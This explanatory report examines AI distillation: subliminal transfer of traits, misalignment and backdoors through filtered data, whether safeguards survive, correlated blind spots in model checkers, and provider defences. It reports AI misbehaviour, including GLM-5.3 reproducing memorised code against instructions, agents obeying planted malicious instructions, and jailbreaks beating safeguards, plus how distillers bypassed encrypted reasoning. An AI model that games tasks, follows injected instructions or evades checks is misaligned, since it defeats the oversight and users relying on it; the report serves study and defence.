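Distillation would produce a lag, because a student can't learn from a teacher that doesn't exist yet. But a company that never distilled could also trail by four months if it had fewer chips or waited for others to publish new methods. CNAS points out that the pattern of scores is ambiguous too. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than in abstract puzzles, which could mean that programming skill is easier to distil or that Chinese developers concentrate on useful work.

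Changes in the American lead don't fit a simple link with the alleged campaigns. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the online companion to an October 2026 report from SCSP, a Washington policy group, charts the lead using Epoch AI's index. It fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025. SCSP says that "convergence does not establish causation", and the US agencies date the campaigns from late 2024, by which time much of that narrowing may already have happened. The lead then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, while the campaigns allegedly continued. However, it might have grown more without distillation, and distillation may also have contributed to the earlier narrowing, since developers may have trained on ChatGPT's answers before the campaigns began.

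CNAS says a direct measurement would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. With the developer's cooperation, an auditor could estimate the gain from distilled data in later training for much less. The developer would return to its saved pre-trained model and repeat only the later training, replacing the teacher's examples with its own model's best answers or with solutions by paid experts. This would compare the released model with a realistic alternative, but it wouldn't capture any gain from distilled text used in pre-training.

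## Checking which traits, flaws and safeguards a student inherits

A developer distils a teacher to gain its skills, but the student may also inherit unintended habits, and it may not inherit the teacher's safeguards. Some inherited flaws are easy to trace because they appear in the training data, such as a formula that the teacher keeps misstating. Other traits can pass through data that looks harmless.

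### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and the journal Nature published their work in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open-weight models. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Instruct one copy of Qwen2.5-7B, the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as the wolf.
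2. Have the teacher continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on those numbers without mentioning the animal.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

Before the training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Afterwards, the students did so in up to 50.4%, depending on the training settings. Nief and colleagues found no such effect with dolphins.

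A fondness for wolves is harmless, and researchers use it because it's easy to count. Cloud and colleagues got a more worrying result when they tested for misalignment, meaning hostile or harmful answers to innocent questions. They fine-tuned a teacher to write insecure code, which made it misaligned in general. A student trained on the teacher's filtered numbers sometimes gave misaligned answers too.

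Skills can transfer in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used a teacher that counted the letters in words correctly 97.6% of the time. The student, a copy of the teacher's original model, was trained on the teacher's answers to 11,000 general requests from the Alpaca collection. Its letter-counting accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points, while a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same requests stayed at 26.6%. The paper also reports the transfer of backdoors, which are behaviours that stay hidden until a particular input triggers them.

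### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how this could happen. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the theorem as showing that, if a student and teacher started from the same weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves it, under suitable conditions, in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change.

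A made-up model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, shows the idea. Its preference for owls is 2*a* + *b*, and the number it writes is *a* + 3*b*. Fine-tuning the teacher to prefer owls raises *a* by 0.20 and *b* by 0.10, which also happens to raise the number it writes. The student is trained only on that number. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, which here is 1 for *a* and 3 for *b*. To match the teacher's number, the student therefore raises *a* by 0.05 and *b* by 0.15.

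| Model | Change in *a* | Change in *b* | Change in the number | Change in liking for owls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Student with the same starting model | +0.05 | +0.15 | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| Student whose liking for owls is 2*a* − *b* | +0.05 | +0.15 | +0.50 | −0.05 |

The second-row student's preference for owls increased, although its training data never mentioned them. The last student learned the same number equally well, but its weights serve different functions, so its preference for owls fell slightly.

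In general, let Δ be the teacher's change in weights, *j* the effect of each weight on the output, and *η* the size of the training step. The student's change is *s* = *η*(*j*·Δ)*j*, so

$$s \cdot \Delta = \eta\,(j \cdot \Delta)^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's, regardless of what the teacher was writing about. If the teacher took a small step towards liking owls, the student also moves that way or, at worst, stays where it was.

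The theorem covers only one small training step. Real fine-tuning takes many steps on sampled text, so the theorem suggests the direction of the change but doesn't predict how strong the trait will be. It also gives no guarantee for a student that started from different weights than its teacher, and Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely failed between such models.

### Transfer between different models

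Later experiments mostly confirm that a shared starting point makes a large difference, but they disagree about whether the effect disappears without it.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested Qwen and OLMo as teacher and student in both directions.

| Trait | Qwen before | Qwen taught by OLMo | OLMo before | OLMo taught by Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
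| Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 6.2% |

None of the six students clearly acquired the preference. OLMo's small rise for dogs is unsurprising among six comparisons. Several students mentioned the animal much less than before, so training on numbers can shift a model's preferences regardless of the teacher's preference. An evaluator therefore needs a control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, as well as a measurement from before the training.

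The letter-counting skill didn't cross between families either. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) did find some transfer between families, using far more data. A Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on them, a Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had a single run, though smaller experiments with two runs per student showed the same gap.

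Tang and colleagues did the most to separate the things two models can share. They trained thousands of students on number lists, using small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every control student.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
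| Pythia, same random starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points | 85.7 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points | 61.1 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points | 50.2 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and pre-training data | 37% | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points | 18.9 points |

The gains are in the probability that the student assigns to the animal's name. Even the 14% in the last row is well above chance, so transfer doesn't require a shared starting point, though the gains are usually small without one. Sharing random starting weights doesn't account for all of the transfer either. In the second row, two Pythia models started with identical weights but were trained on the same text in a different order, and transfer between them was much weaker than from a model to its own copy. In practice,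 the useful check is whether the teacher and student share a pre-trained model.

The largest effects in Pythia often appeared after the students had trained for so long that they had become worse at predicting ordinary text. A commercial developer would notice that and stop training sooner.

Transfer between model families is easier when the student has access to the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues had students write ordinary text and learn from the teacher's probabilities at each position, and the teacher's preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of those pairs, the student picked up more of the preference than it did from a teacher made from its own base model. APIs rarely return these probabilities, so this matters more for students of open-weight teachers than for students of Claude.

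Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 papers, by Draganov and colleagues and by Aden-Ali and colleagues, in which preferences also passed between model families through filtered prose. Prose can carry far more meaning than digits, and most distillation data is prose and code, so the failures to pass traits between families through number lists are less reassuring than they look.

### Competing explanations, and a trap for testers

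Researchers haven't agreed on how the numbers carry the trait. Schrodi and colleagues traced it to a minority of tokens where the teacher's choice differs from another model's, and Nief and colleagues report that masking these tokens during training removes the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* describes the trait as a direction in the model's internal activity. Number lists can teach a model to favour cats when adding that direction to the model by hand also makes it favour cats, and they fail when the addition has no effect. Tang and colleagues found this relationship in Pythia too, but it disappeared once they controlled for the strength of the teacher's preference.

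Tang and colleagues also tested the simplest explanation, that the teacher uses some numbers more often. They measured how often a biased teacher began a list with each number, then drew random numbers at those rates, which removed any pattern in the sequence. The random lists produced 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers from one of OpenAI's small models, most of the effect vanished. A filter designed around one of these patterns might work for one teacher and miss the trait in another.

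Nief and colleagues argue that the whole effect is a by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. A setting called the rank determines the correction's size. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, rank 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The preference for wolves peaked at rank 32 and had almost gone by rank 512, at 10.3%. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared.

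A large developer may not be able to avoid the problem by training all of a model's weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer that way, in a Pythia model less than a fortieth the size of Nief and colleagues' Qwen. The two results may both be right for their own models, and neither shows what happens in a model with a trillion weights.

Nief and colleagues also varied the system prompt that gives the model its name. They trained one Qwen student on numbers with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT.

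| Instruction during the test | Answers mentioning wolves |
|---|---|
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 97.9% |
| None | 13.0% |
| "You are Qwen…" | 0.9% |

The student's interest in wolves appeared in full only in the setting it had trained in, so a tester who used Qwen's default system prompt would have concluded that it had none. Similarly, a buyer who tests a model without a system prompt and then deploys it with a long one has tested something different from what customers will use.

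*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) reports that some students developed preferences for traits similar but not identical to the teacher's. Tests for an inherited trait should therefore cover similar traits as well.

### When the safety of filtered data depends on ancestry

Suppose a vendor sells 100,000 programming solutions written by a modified version of Qwen. Every solution passes its tests, and the vendor has removed anything offensive. One customer fine-tunes Qwen on the solutions, and another fine-tunes Llama on the same solutions. The fine-tuned Qwen is much more likely to also inherit whatever traits the modification gave the teacher, and neither customer can find that out by reading the solutions.

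To judge the risk, a customer needs to know which model wrote the data and which model that one came from. Undeclared lineage can hide either fact. If Cursor had never acknowledged that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, a company fine-tuning Kimi on Composer's answers would have assumed that the teacher was unrelated to its own model, when the two were closely related.

Testing the teacher's behaviour helps predict what a student will inherit, but it is not enough. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that expressed the same preference in different places and with different wording. Some teachers with about equally strong preferences differed greatly in how much of the preference they passed on to their students.

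Even careful developers can get their models' origins wrong. Tang and colleagues discovered that several Pythia models, published as having different random starting weights, had started from the same ones, so they had to train new models for their comparison. An auditor who relied on the published description would have treated the models as more distinct than they were.

The research is mildly reassuring for the disputes between American and Chinese companies. There is no public evidence that Kimi or GLM shares Claude's weights, so the strongest form of subliminal learning is unlikely between Claude and either model. It is a much bigger concern among the many companies that build on Qwen, Llama or Kimi and then exchange training data.

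### Whether safeguards survive distillation

Anthropic argued in its February report that models built by illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the teacher's safeguards, so that dangerous capabilities spread "with many protections stripped out entirely". If the student's developer then publishes the weights, nobody can control who uses them. Anthropic gave no measurements of how often any distilled model refuses harmful requests.

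The argument is plausible for two reasons. First, some safeguards are separate from the teacher's answers, so a student trained on that text doesn't inherit them. For example, a provider can run separate software that screens requests and replies, and it can close a customer's account. Second, developers filter out the examples that would teach refusal. If a teacher refuses 2,000 of 100,000 programming requests, and the developer keeps only the solutions that pass a test, the training set contains none of the refusals.

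But a developer doesn't have to leave refusals out. It can keep the teacher's, write its own, or have the teacher help with restrictions the teacher doesn't share. DeepSeek may have done the last of these. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe" answers about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from those subjects.

Government tests show that several Chinese models have weaker protection than American ones in at least some areas. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. According to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those running on American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. In simulations,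 attackers got DeepSeek V3.1 to send phishing emails in 48% of cases and GPT-5 in none.

CAISI called the performance of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on safeguards and security "mixed" in July 2026. The model would help develop cyber exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws. CAISI also tested Kimi K3 with the UK's AI Security Institute, and reported that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations either.

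These results are compatible with Anthropic's argument but don't test it, because they compare models from developers who differ in much more than whether they distilled anything. A Chinese company that had never used an American model might also release a model with weak safeguards. In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* lists one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk and nine as medium risk. CAICT published most of its results without naming the models, so outsiders can't relate those ratings to any alleged distillation.

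### GLM-5.3

Zhipu's next model is a better case because several organisations tested it and Zhipu has disclosed some of how it was made. In its Hugging Face description, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu says that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", meaning the stages after pre-training. Zhipu also says that cyber ability developed faster than it expected.

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, so the material it allegedly cleaned and graded with Claude that summer could have gone into the model. Anthropic's account doesn't establish that the material did.

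Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. The company also said it had added safeguards against malicious requests and would limit the most sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

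The tests disagree about how well this worked:

- Anthropic's researchers found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, and that the same techniques failed against "safeguarded" Claude models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say Zhipu released the model "without meaningful safeguards".
- In the same research, GLM-5.3 as released refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models when nobody tried to get round its safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.
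- Irregular, an AI security company, ran the model through 13 simulated attacks. It completed three of them at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Zhipu didn't immediately respond to a request for comment.

The second result fits poorly with Anthropic's February argument. If Zhipu did distil Claude, the student still refused at a normal rate, so its protections were not "stripped out entirely", but it lacked resistance to people who tried to get round the refusals. Irregular's result probably differs because Irregular gave the model long tasks to carry out in a simulated network. A model can learn to decline an openly harmful question without recognising the same harm in step 40 of a technical job.

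Anthropic sells a competing product and favours regulation, so its description of the safeguards calls for some caution. The comparison with Claude may also be uneven, because the word "safeguarded" suggests that the Claude models had protection beyond their own refusals, and no student could have learned that protection from their answers. Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 can also modify the weights to remove the refusals, as Anthropic did in part of its test. Publishing the weights creates this weakness, even in a model trained without a teacher.

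Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the testers had told it not to, which is the main point of *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Reinforcement learning can produce such behaviour without any teacher, because it rewards a correct result even when the model broke a rule to get it. To call the flaw inherited, an evaluator would have to find it at an unusual rate in the alleged teacher and show that GLM-5.2 had less of it.

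### Separating a lost safeguard from one nobody added

A model straight out of pre-training hardly refuses anything, because it has only learned to continue text. If a developer distils a teacher into such a model and releases it without safety training, the developer never added a safeguard that distillation could have removed.

The question makes sense only for a student that already refused harmful requests. Even then, an evaluator has to separate the teacher's influence from that of fine-tuning in general. A developer could do this by training several versions of the same model. The figures here are invented.

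| Version | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| The original chat model | 90% |
| Fine-tuned on its own correct solutions to programming problems | 70% |
| Fine-tuned on the teacher's solutions to the same problems | 65% |
| The third version, with the developer's safety training added | 92% |

Refusals fall by 25 points between the first version and the third. Twenty of those points would have been lost without a teacher, because the second version learned from no other model but was also trained on examples that never refuse, so only five can be due to the teacher. The last row shows that the developer could have repaired the damage, so releasing the third version would have been the developer's own decision.

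An outsider can run part of this test on DeepSeek's declared students. Both R1-Distill-Llama-70B and the Llama model it started from can be downloaded, so anyone can compare their refusals. The second row is harder because an outsider would have to do the fine-tuning. Only Zhipu has what is needed to test GLM-5.3. GLM-5.2 has the same base, but Zhipu changed everything else between the two, so comparing them would not isolate the cause of any difference.

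This distinction matters to regulators because the remedies differ. If distillation itself destroyed safeguards, preventing it would make new models safer. But if developers are choosing not to add safeguards, stopping distillation might leave their models less capable and just as likely to help an attacker. The GLM-5.3 results suggest that the developer's choices matter more, but they can't settle the question because they cover only one model, whose teacher is unconfirmed.

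### Models that fail together

Companies increasingly use one model to check another's work. The benefit depends on the two making different mistakes, which is less likely if they are related.

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of the faults in a piece of software. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If they have exactly the same blind spots, they miss 10% together and the second checker adds nothing. For cases in between, let *m* be the share of faults each one misses and *ρ* the correlation between their misses:

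$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

| Correlation | Faults missed by both, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 nearly triples the number of faults that get through. A company that reported "99% detection" because each of its two checkers catches 90% would be assuming that their misses are independent, as in the first row, without testing it.

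Related checkers can also make the remaining risk look smaller than it is. A common way to estimate the total number of faults is to multiply the two checkers' counts and divide by the number that both found. If there are 1,000 faults and each checker finds 900, independent checkers have 810 in common, and the estimate is 900 × 900 / 810 = 1,000. They found 990 between them, so about 10 remain. If the checkers share all their blind spots, they find the same 900 faults and the estimate is 900 × 900 / 900 = 900, so no faults appear to remain when 100 do.

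Models related by distillation or shared weights can have the same blind spots. A company that had Composer 2 write its code and Kimi K2.5 review it might wrongly believe it had two independent suppliers. But unrelated models may not be independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors. Similar training data could explain this without any distillation, so someone who knows two models' ancestry still needs to measure how much their errors overlap.

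*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that models used as graders tend to prefer students trained on the grader's own outputs or on those of a closely related model. The grader may rate a student's answer above an equally good one because the student's style resembles its own.

An evaluator can estimate a grader's bias toward its own student by swapping graders. Suppose model G taught student A, and model H taught student B. G picks A's answers in 60% of comparisons, while H picks them in only 46%. If both graders are equally biased toward their own students, A's true rate is halfway between, at 53%, and each grader's bias adds 7 points to its own student's rate. An evaluator who used only G would have reported a clear win for A.

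If Zhipu did use Claude as a grader during training, GLM may have learned to produce answers that Claude rates highly. A buyer who asks Claude to compare GLM with its rivals could then get a result that overrates GLM, even if nobody cheated on the evaluation.

### Checks to run when the ancestry is unknown

The white-box and black-box tests may narrow down a model's ancestors. Whether or not they succeed, a buyer or evaluator can run these checks on the model itself:

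1. Ask the developer which models wrote, rewrote or graded the fine-tuning data, and which pre-trained model each of those came from. If the answer is "unknown", assume that the teacher and student could share a base.
2. Test with the exact standing instructions, tools and settings planned for use. Then repeat the tests with no instructions and with the model's default ones, and look for behaviour that appears in only one of the three.
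3. Put the same questions to the model that the suspect started from, if it is available, and to at least one unrelated model of similar age and ability. A trait that all of them show isn't evidence of inheritance.
4. Collect enough answers to find uncommon behaviour. If a harmful trait doesn't appear in 300 independent answers, its true rate on such questions is probably below 1%, but it could still appear thousands of times in a million conversations.
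5. Measure refusals separately for direct questions and for long tasks with tools. Have a qualified tester try to get past the refusals, and record which protections belong to the model and which to the service that hosts it. A buyer who plans to run the weights on its own computers will have only the former.
6. Before relying on two models to check each other, plant a few hundred known faults and count how many both miss. If each misses 10% of 500 faults, about five joint misses would be consistent with independence, and 25 would not.
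7. Have graders from at least two separate developers compare the answers, and include tasks that people or software can mark. If the graders disagree in favour of their own relatives, trust the marked tasks.
8. Repeat the checks when the developer updates the model. An update that nobody announces could change how the model handles a dangerous request, much as Kimi K3's answers about its own name changed within days.

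## Limiting distillation through an API

Proving distillation afterwards is slow and often inconclusive, so providers also try to prevent it. They can verify who their customers are, limit how much each one uses, hide the model's reasoning, block suspicious requests, share intelligence, or alter the answers to make them less useful for training a student model. All of these measures also affect honest customers, because a request made to collect training data can look exactly like one from someone who just wants the answer.

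### Identity checks and usage limits

A provider can ask for a phone number, a payment card or an identity document before it opens an account. In February Anthropic announced stricter verification for educational and research accounts. Honest applicants lose time and privacy, and those not affiliated with a company or university may fail the check.

A usage limit restricts how many answers each account can collect. Alibaba's alleged campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from about 3,500 accounts. If Anthropic had capped every account at 100 exchanges a day, the campaign would have needed nearly 30,000 accounts to match that rate. That would have been more expensive but feasible, since Anthropic had already attributed over 25,000 accounts to Alibaba in June. The cap wouldn't have affected the thinly spread campaign that OpenAI described, but a programmer running several coding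 agents could reach it in a morning.

There is also a market for evading identity checks. A Risky Business newsletter published by Lawfare in July 2026 describes intermediaries that register accounts in bulk, forge documents and recruit real people to pass in-person checks. Their customers include Chinese academics, students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. They pay as much as 70% to 90% less than the official price, partly because some resellers also sell model developers logs of the requests and replies. A strict check might therefore reject an honest student but admit a reseller with forged documents.

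Some resellers cheat their customers by charging for a leading model and sending the requests to a cheaper one. A developer that buys logs of these exchanges to train a student model may not know which model produced the responses, so even its private records of the student's lineage could be wrong.

### Hiding the reasoning trace

Anthropic's API returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks". The customer's software sends the blocks back with the next request, so Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning without the customer reading it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that distillers bypassed the encryption by altering earlier parts of a conversation. The API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they differ.

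The rule covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other recent models, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts.

Legitimate software also sometimes edits a conversation, for example to shorten a long one or add a tool partway through. Its developers must either change the software or let the API discard the affected reasoning. If the API discards it, Claude may write many more tokens to compensate, and the customer pays for them.

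On some of these models, only the account that created a thinking block, or a linked account, can use it. Distillers therefore can't carry a conversation's reasoning over to a new account after a ban, and a leaked transcript is less likely to expose private information. The restriction also makes research harder to repeat. If a scientist at another institution continues a colleague's published conversation, the API drops Claude's earlier reasoning, so the test isn't quite the same.

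Many providers give customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full reasoning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues tested how much protection this offers. They trained one small Llama model on a teacher's full reasoning and another on approximate reasoning reconstructed from the teacher's summaries and answers. At first, the model trained on reconstructions did worse on hard mathematics problems. After both models went through reinforcement learning, the gap practically disappeared, and both did better than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone.

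Results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. The researchers had obtained these models' hidden reasoning through a weakness they reported to the providers. An imperfect reconstruction can be enough because reinforcement learning needs only occasional successes to reward. But the students had only 3 billion weights, and all the problems were mathematical. The main comparison also leaves out an easier test, on which training on reconstructions sometimes damaged the student's existing knowledge more.

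### What outside researchers lose

Hiding a model's reasoning also hides it from safety researchers. A trace might show that the model suspected it was being tested, or considered breaking a rule before deciding against it. The final answer would show neither, and a summary could easily omit them. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) lists this pressure to hide or summarise reasoning among the harms of distillation.

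Researchers could still study the traces of open-weight models, though they wouldn't learn much about Claude from them. A provider could also give selected researchers the full traces, but it would then be choosing who checks its work. Even a full trace isn't necessarily an accurate account of how a model reached its answer.

Even so, Javaheri and colleagues' results suggest that summaries may hinder safety research more than they hinder distillation, at least if the results hold for larger models. A reconstructed trace can train a student model without matching the real one, but it is no use to a safety researcher, who wants to know what the model actually wrote. Summaries also reduce the risk of a model revealing passwords or access keys it has memorised.

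Several black-box tests of a model's ancestry need token probabilities, so a provider that hides them also makes it harder for outsiders to check its own allegations of distillation.

### Anthropic's October results

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic reported that distillers were harvesting about 90% to 99% less reasoning because of new controls. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters story, states the same claim as a 10- to 100-fold drop in the reasoning tokens distillers extract.

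The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three groups of controls. Anthropic restricts the movement of reasoning between accounts. It uses a classifier to block attempts to extract reasoning. Persistent abusers face usage caps, charges for blocked requests and bans, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts.

The charges make it expensive to keep trying requests until one gets through. But if Anthropic mistook an honest customer for a persistent abuser, the customer would pay for answers it never received, so a fair system needs appeals and refunds.

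Anthropic took these measurements of its own controls, and it can count only the extraction it detects. If some distillers had switched to methods that Anthropic doesn't recognise, its count would have fallen even though they were still extracting outputs. The count also covers only reasoning tokens, not the summaries and answers that worked almost as well in Javaheri and colleagues' tests. It reflects the distillers Anthropic has faced so far, and a more skilled and persistent one might get much further.

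The difference between a 90% cut and a 99% cut also matters. If a campaign had been collecting 300 billion reasoning tokens, a 90% cut would leave 30 billion and a 99% cut 3 billion. Epoch AI considers about 4 billion tokens enough to distil DeepSeek-R1.

Anthropic says it has given up significant revenue and turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks. Some of that traffic may have come from resellers' ordinary customers. Anthropic also said Zhipu had tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters.

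### How many blocks are mistakes

Anthropic says its safety system has a false-positive rate of less than 0.1%, which would be low for this kind of software. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* reported in February 2025 that an earlier Anthropic classifier, designed to stop people getting dangerous answers out of Claude, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. On a million requests, the earlier classifier would add 3,800 refusals, while the newer system would wrongly block fewer than 1,000.

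Still, when hostile requests are rare, many blocks will be mistakes, as with alarms about suspicious accounts. Suppose 1,000 of every million requests are hostile, and the classifier catches 95% of them but also blocks 0.1% of the rest. It makes 950 correct blocks and 999 wrong ones. The balance depends on how common hostile requests are:

| Hostile requests per million | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are wrong |
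|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 990 | 9% |

The 95% is an assumption, and Anthropic's real false-positive rate may be well below 0.1%. Neither news report specifies what Anthropic counted, so an auditor should ask for the rate per request and the rate per account. If the rate is 0.1% per request and the errors are independent, a coding agent that sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of at least one wrong block. If it is 0.1% per account, most honest customers would never notice the classifier, but one in 1,000 could lose access.

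Anthropic's classifier has two stages, which can keep errors low without examining every request closely. For example, a quick check might flag 98% of hostile requests and 5% of honest ones. If a slower check then confirmed 97% of the flagged hostile requests and 2% of the flagged honest ones, the two checks together would catch 95% of hostile requests and wrongly flag 0.1% of honest ones. The slower check would have examined only about 5% of the traffic.

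A classifier that judges one request at a time can miss distillation because, as Anthropic observed in February, a distiller's request may look harmless on its own. Javaheri and colleagues therefore recommend judging related requests together. They believe current methods of this kind detect campaigns only in hindsight, partly because distillers spread their requests over many accounts and locations.

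A provider that blocks a whole subject doesn't have to guess each customer's purpose. Claude Fable 5 refuses cybersecurity requests, which reportedly stopped a rival from using it to improve another model's cyber skills. The same refusals force professionals who defend computer systems to get their answers elsewhere.

### Sharing intelligence between companies

A campaign split between Claude, GPT and Gemini may look small to each provider. The US agencies therefore recommend that model developers, cloud companies and resellers pool information. According to Help Net Security, this includes network addresses, web domains, request volumes and timing.

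Sharing warnings also spreads mistakes. If one provider wrongly flags a university's network and three others block it automatically, the university loses access to four services. A provider that receives a warning should treat it as a reason to check its own records and note where the warning came from.

If providers don't cooperate, distillers can move from one to another. Anthropic's October figures cover only Claude, so they can't rule this out. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that companies probably can't close the remaining enforcement gaps by themselves.

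Risky Business is more pessimistic, predicting that the grey market will adapt to any restriction short of an outright ban. It argues that export controls on Fable and Mythos probably would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they kept nearly everyone else from using the models too. Risky Business made this argument three months before Anthropic's announcement. If the claimed 90% fall is real and lasts, controls can achieve more at a single provider than the paper expected. An investigator would need comparable figures from OpenAI, Google and the cloud companies to find out whether distillation has fallen overall.

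### Altering answers so that they teach badly

Instead of refusing a request, a provider can give an answer that is useful to read but harmful to train on. Savani and colleagues designed antidistillation sampling to do this. It is the technique that Xu and colleagues later adapted to mark answers, and it also uses a stand-in for the unknown student:

1. Choose a set of problems that the student should become worse at solving.
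2. Make a copy of the stand-in and adjust its weights very slightly, in the direction that makes it worse at those problems.
3. For every token the teacher might write next, compare the probabilities that the copy and the original stand-in give it.
4. Raise the teacher's score for the tokens that the worsened copy favours.

Let *q* be the stand-in's probabilities, *θ* its weights, *g* the direction in which its error grows fastest and *ε* a very small step. The adjustment for token *t* is

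$$\Delta_t = \frac{\log q_{\theta+\varepsilon g}(t) - \log q_\theta(t)}{\varepsilon}$$

The teacher, with probabilities *p* and temperature *T*, then picks its next token from

$$p'(t) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\log p(t)}{T} + \lambda \Delta_t\right)$$

where *λ* sets the strength. The method relies on a symmetry. If making the stand-in slightly worse makes a token more likely, then training the stand-in on that token makes it slightly worse. Thanks to this symmetry, the provider doesn't have to run a separate training experiment for every possible token.

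A made-up example with *T* = 1 shows why this can hurt the teacher too. Suppose the teacher writes "so" 60% of the time and "therefore" 40%, and the adjustment adds 1.5 to the score of "therefore". Its probability rises to 75%, which does a reader no harm. But adding the same 1.5 to the score of a wrong digit raises its probability from 2% to about 8%. In a solution with ten such digits, the chance of getting them all right falls from 82% to 42%.

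Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek as the teacher, a small Llama model as the student and a small Qwen model as the stand-in for the student. With their method, the teacher still solved 70% of the mathematics problems when training on its answers left the student worse than before distillation. When they instead raised the temperature, which makes the teacher's word choices more random, the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% before its answers harmed the student as much.

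The method clearly beats random noise, but a customer would notice the loss. In one printed example, with the teacher at about 71% accuracy, the reasoning consists of unrelated words and an apology for being unable to help with painting prices, yet the teacher then solves the problem correctly. With the teacher at 82%, the text is close to normal, apart from a few odd words and an arithmetic error.

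In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) measured a similar trade-off. When the teacher lost 20% of its accuracy, the student lost about 40%.

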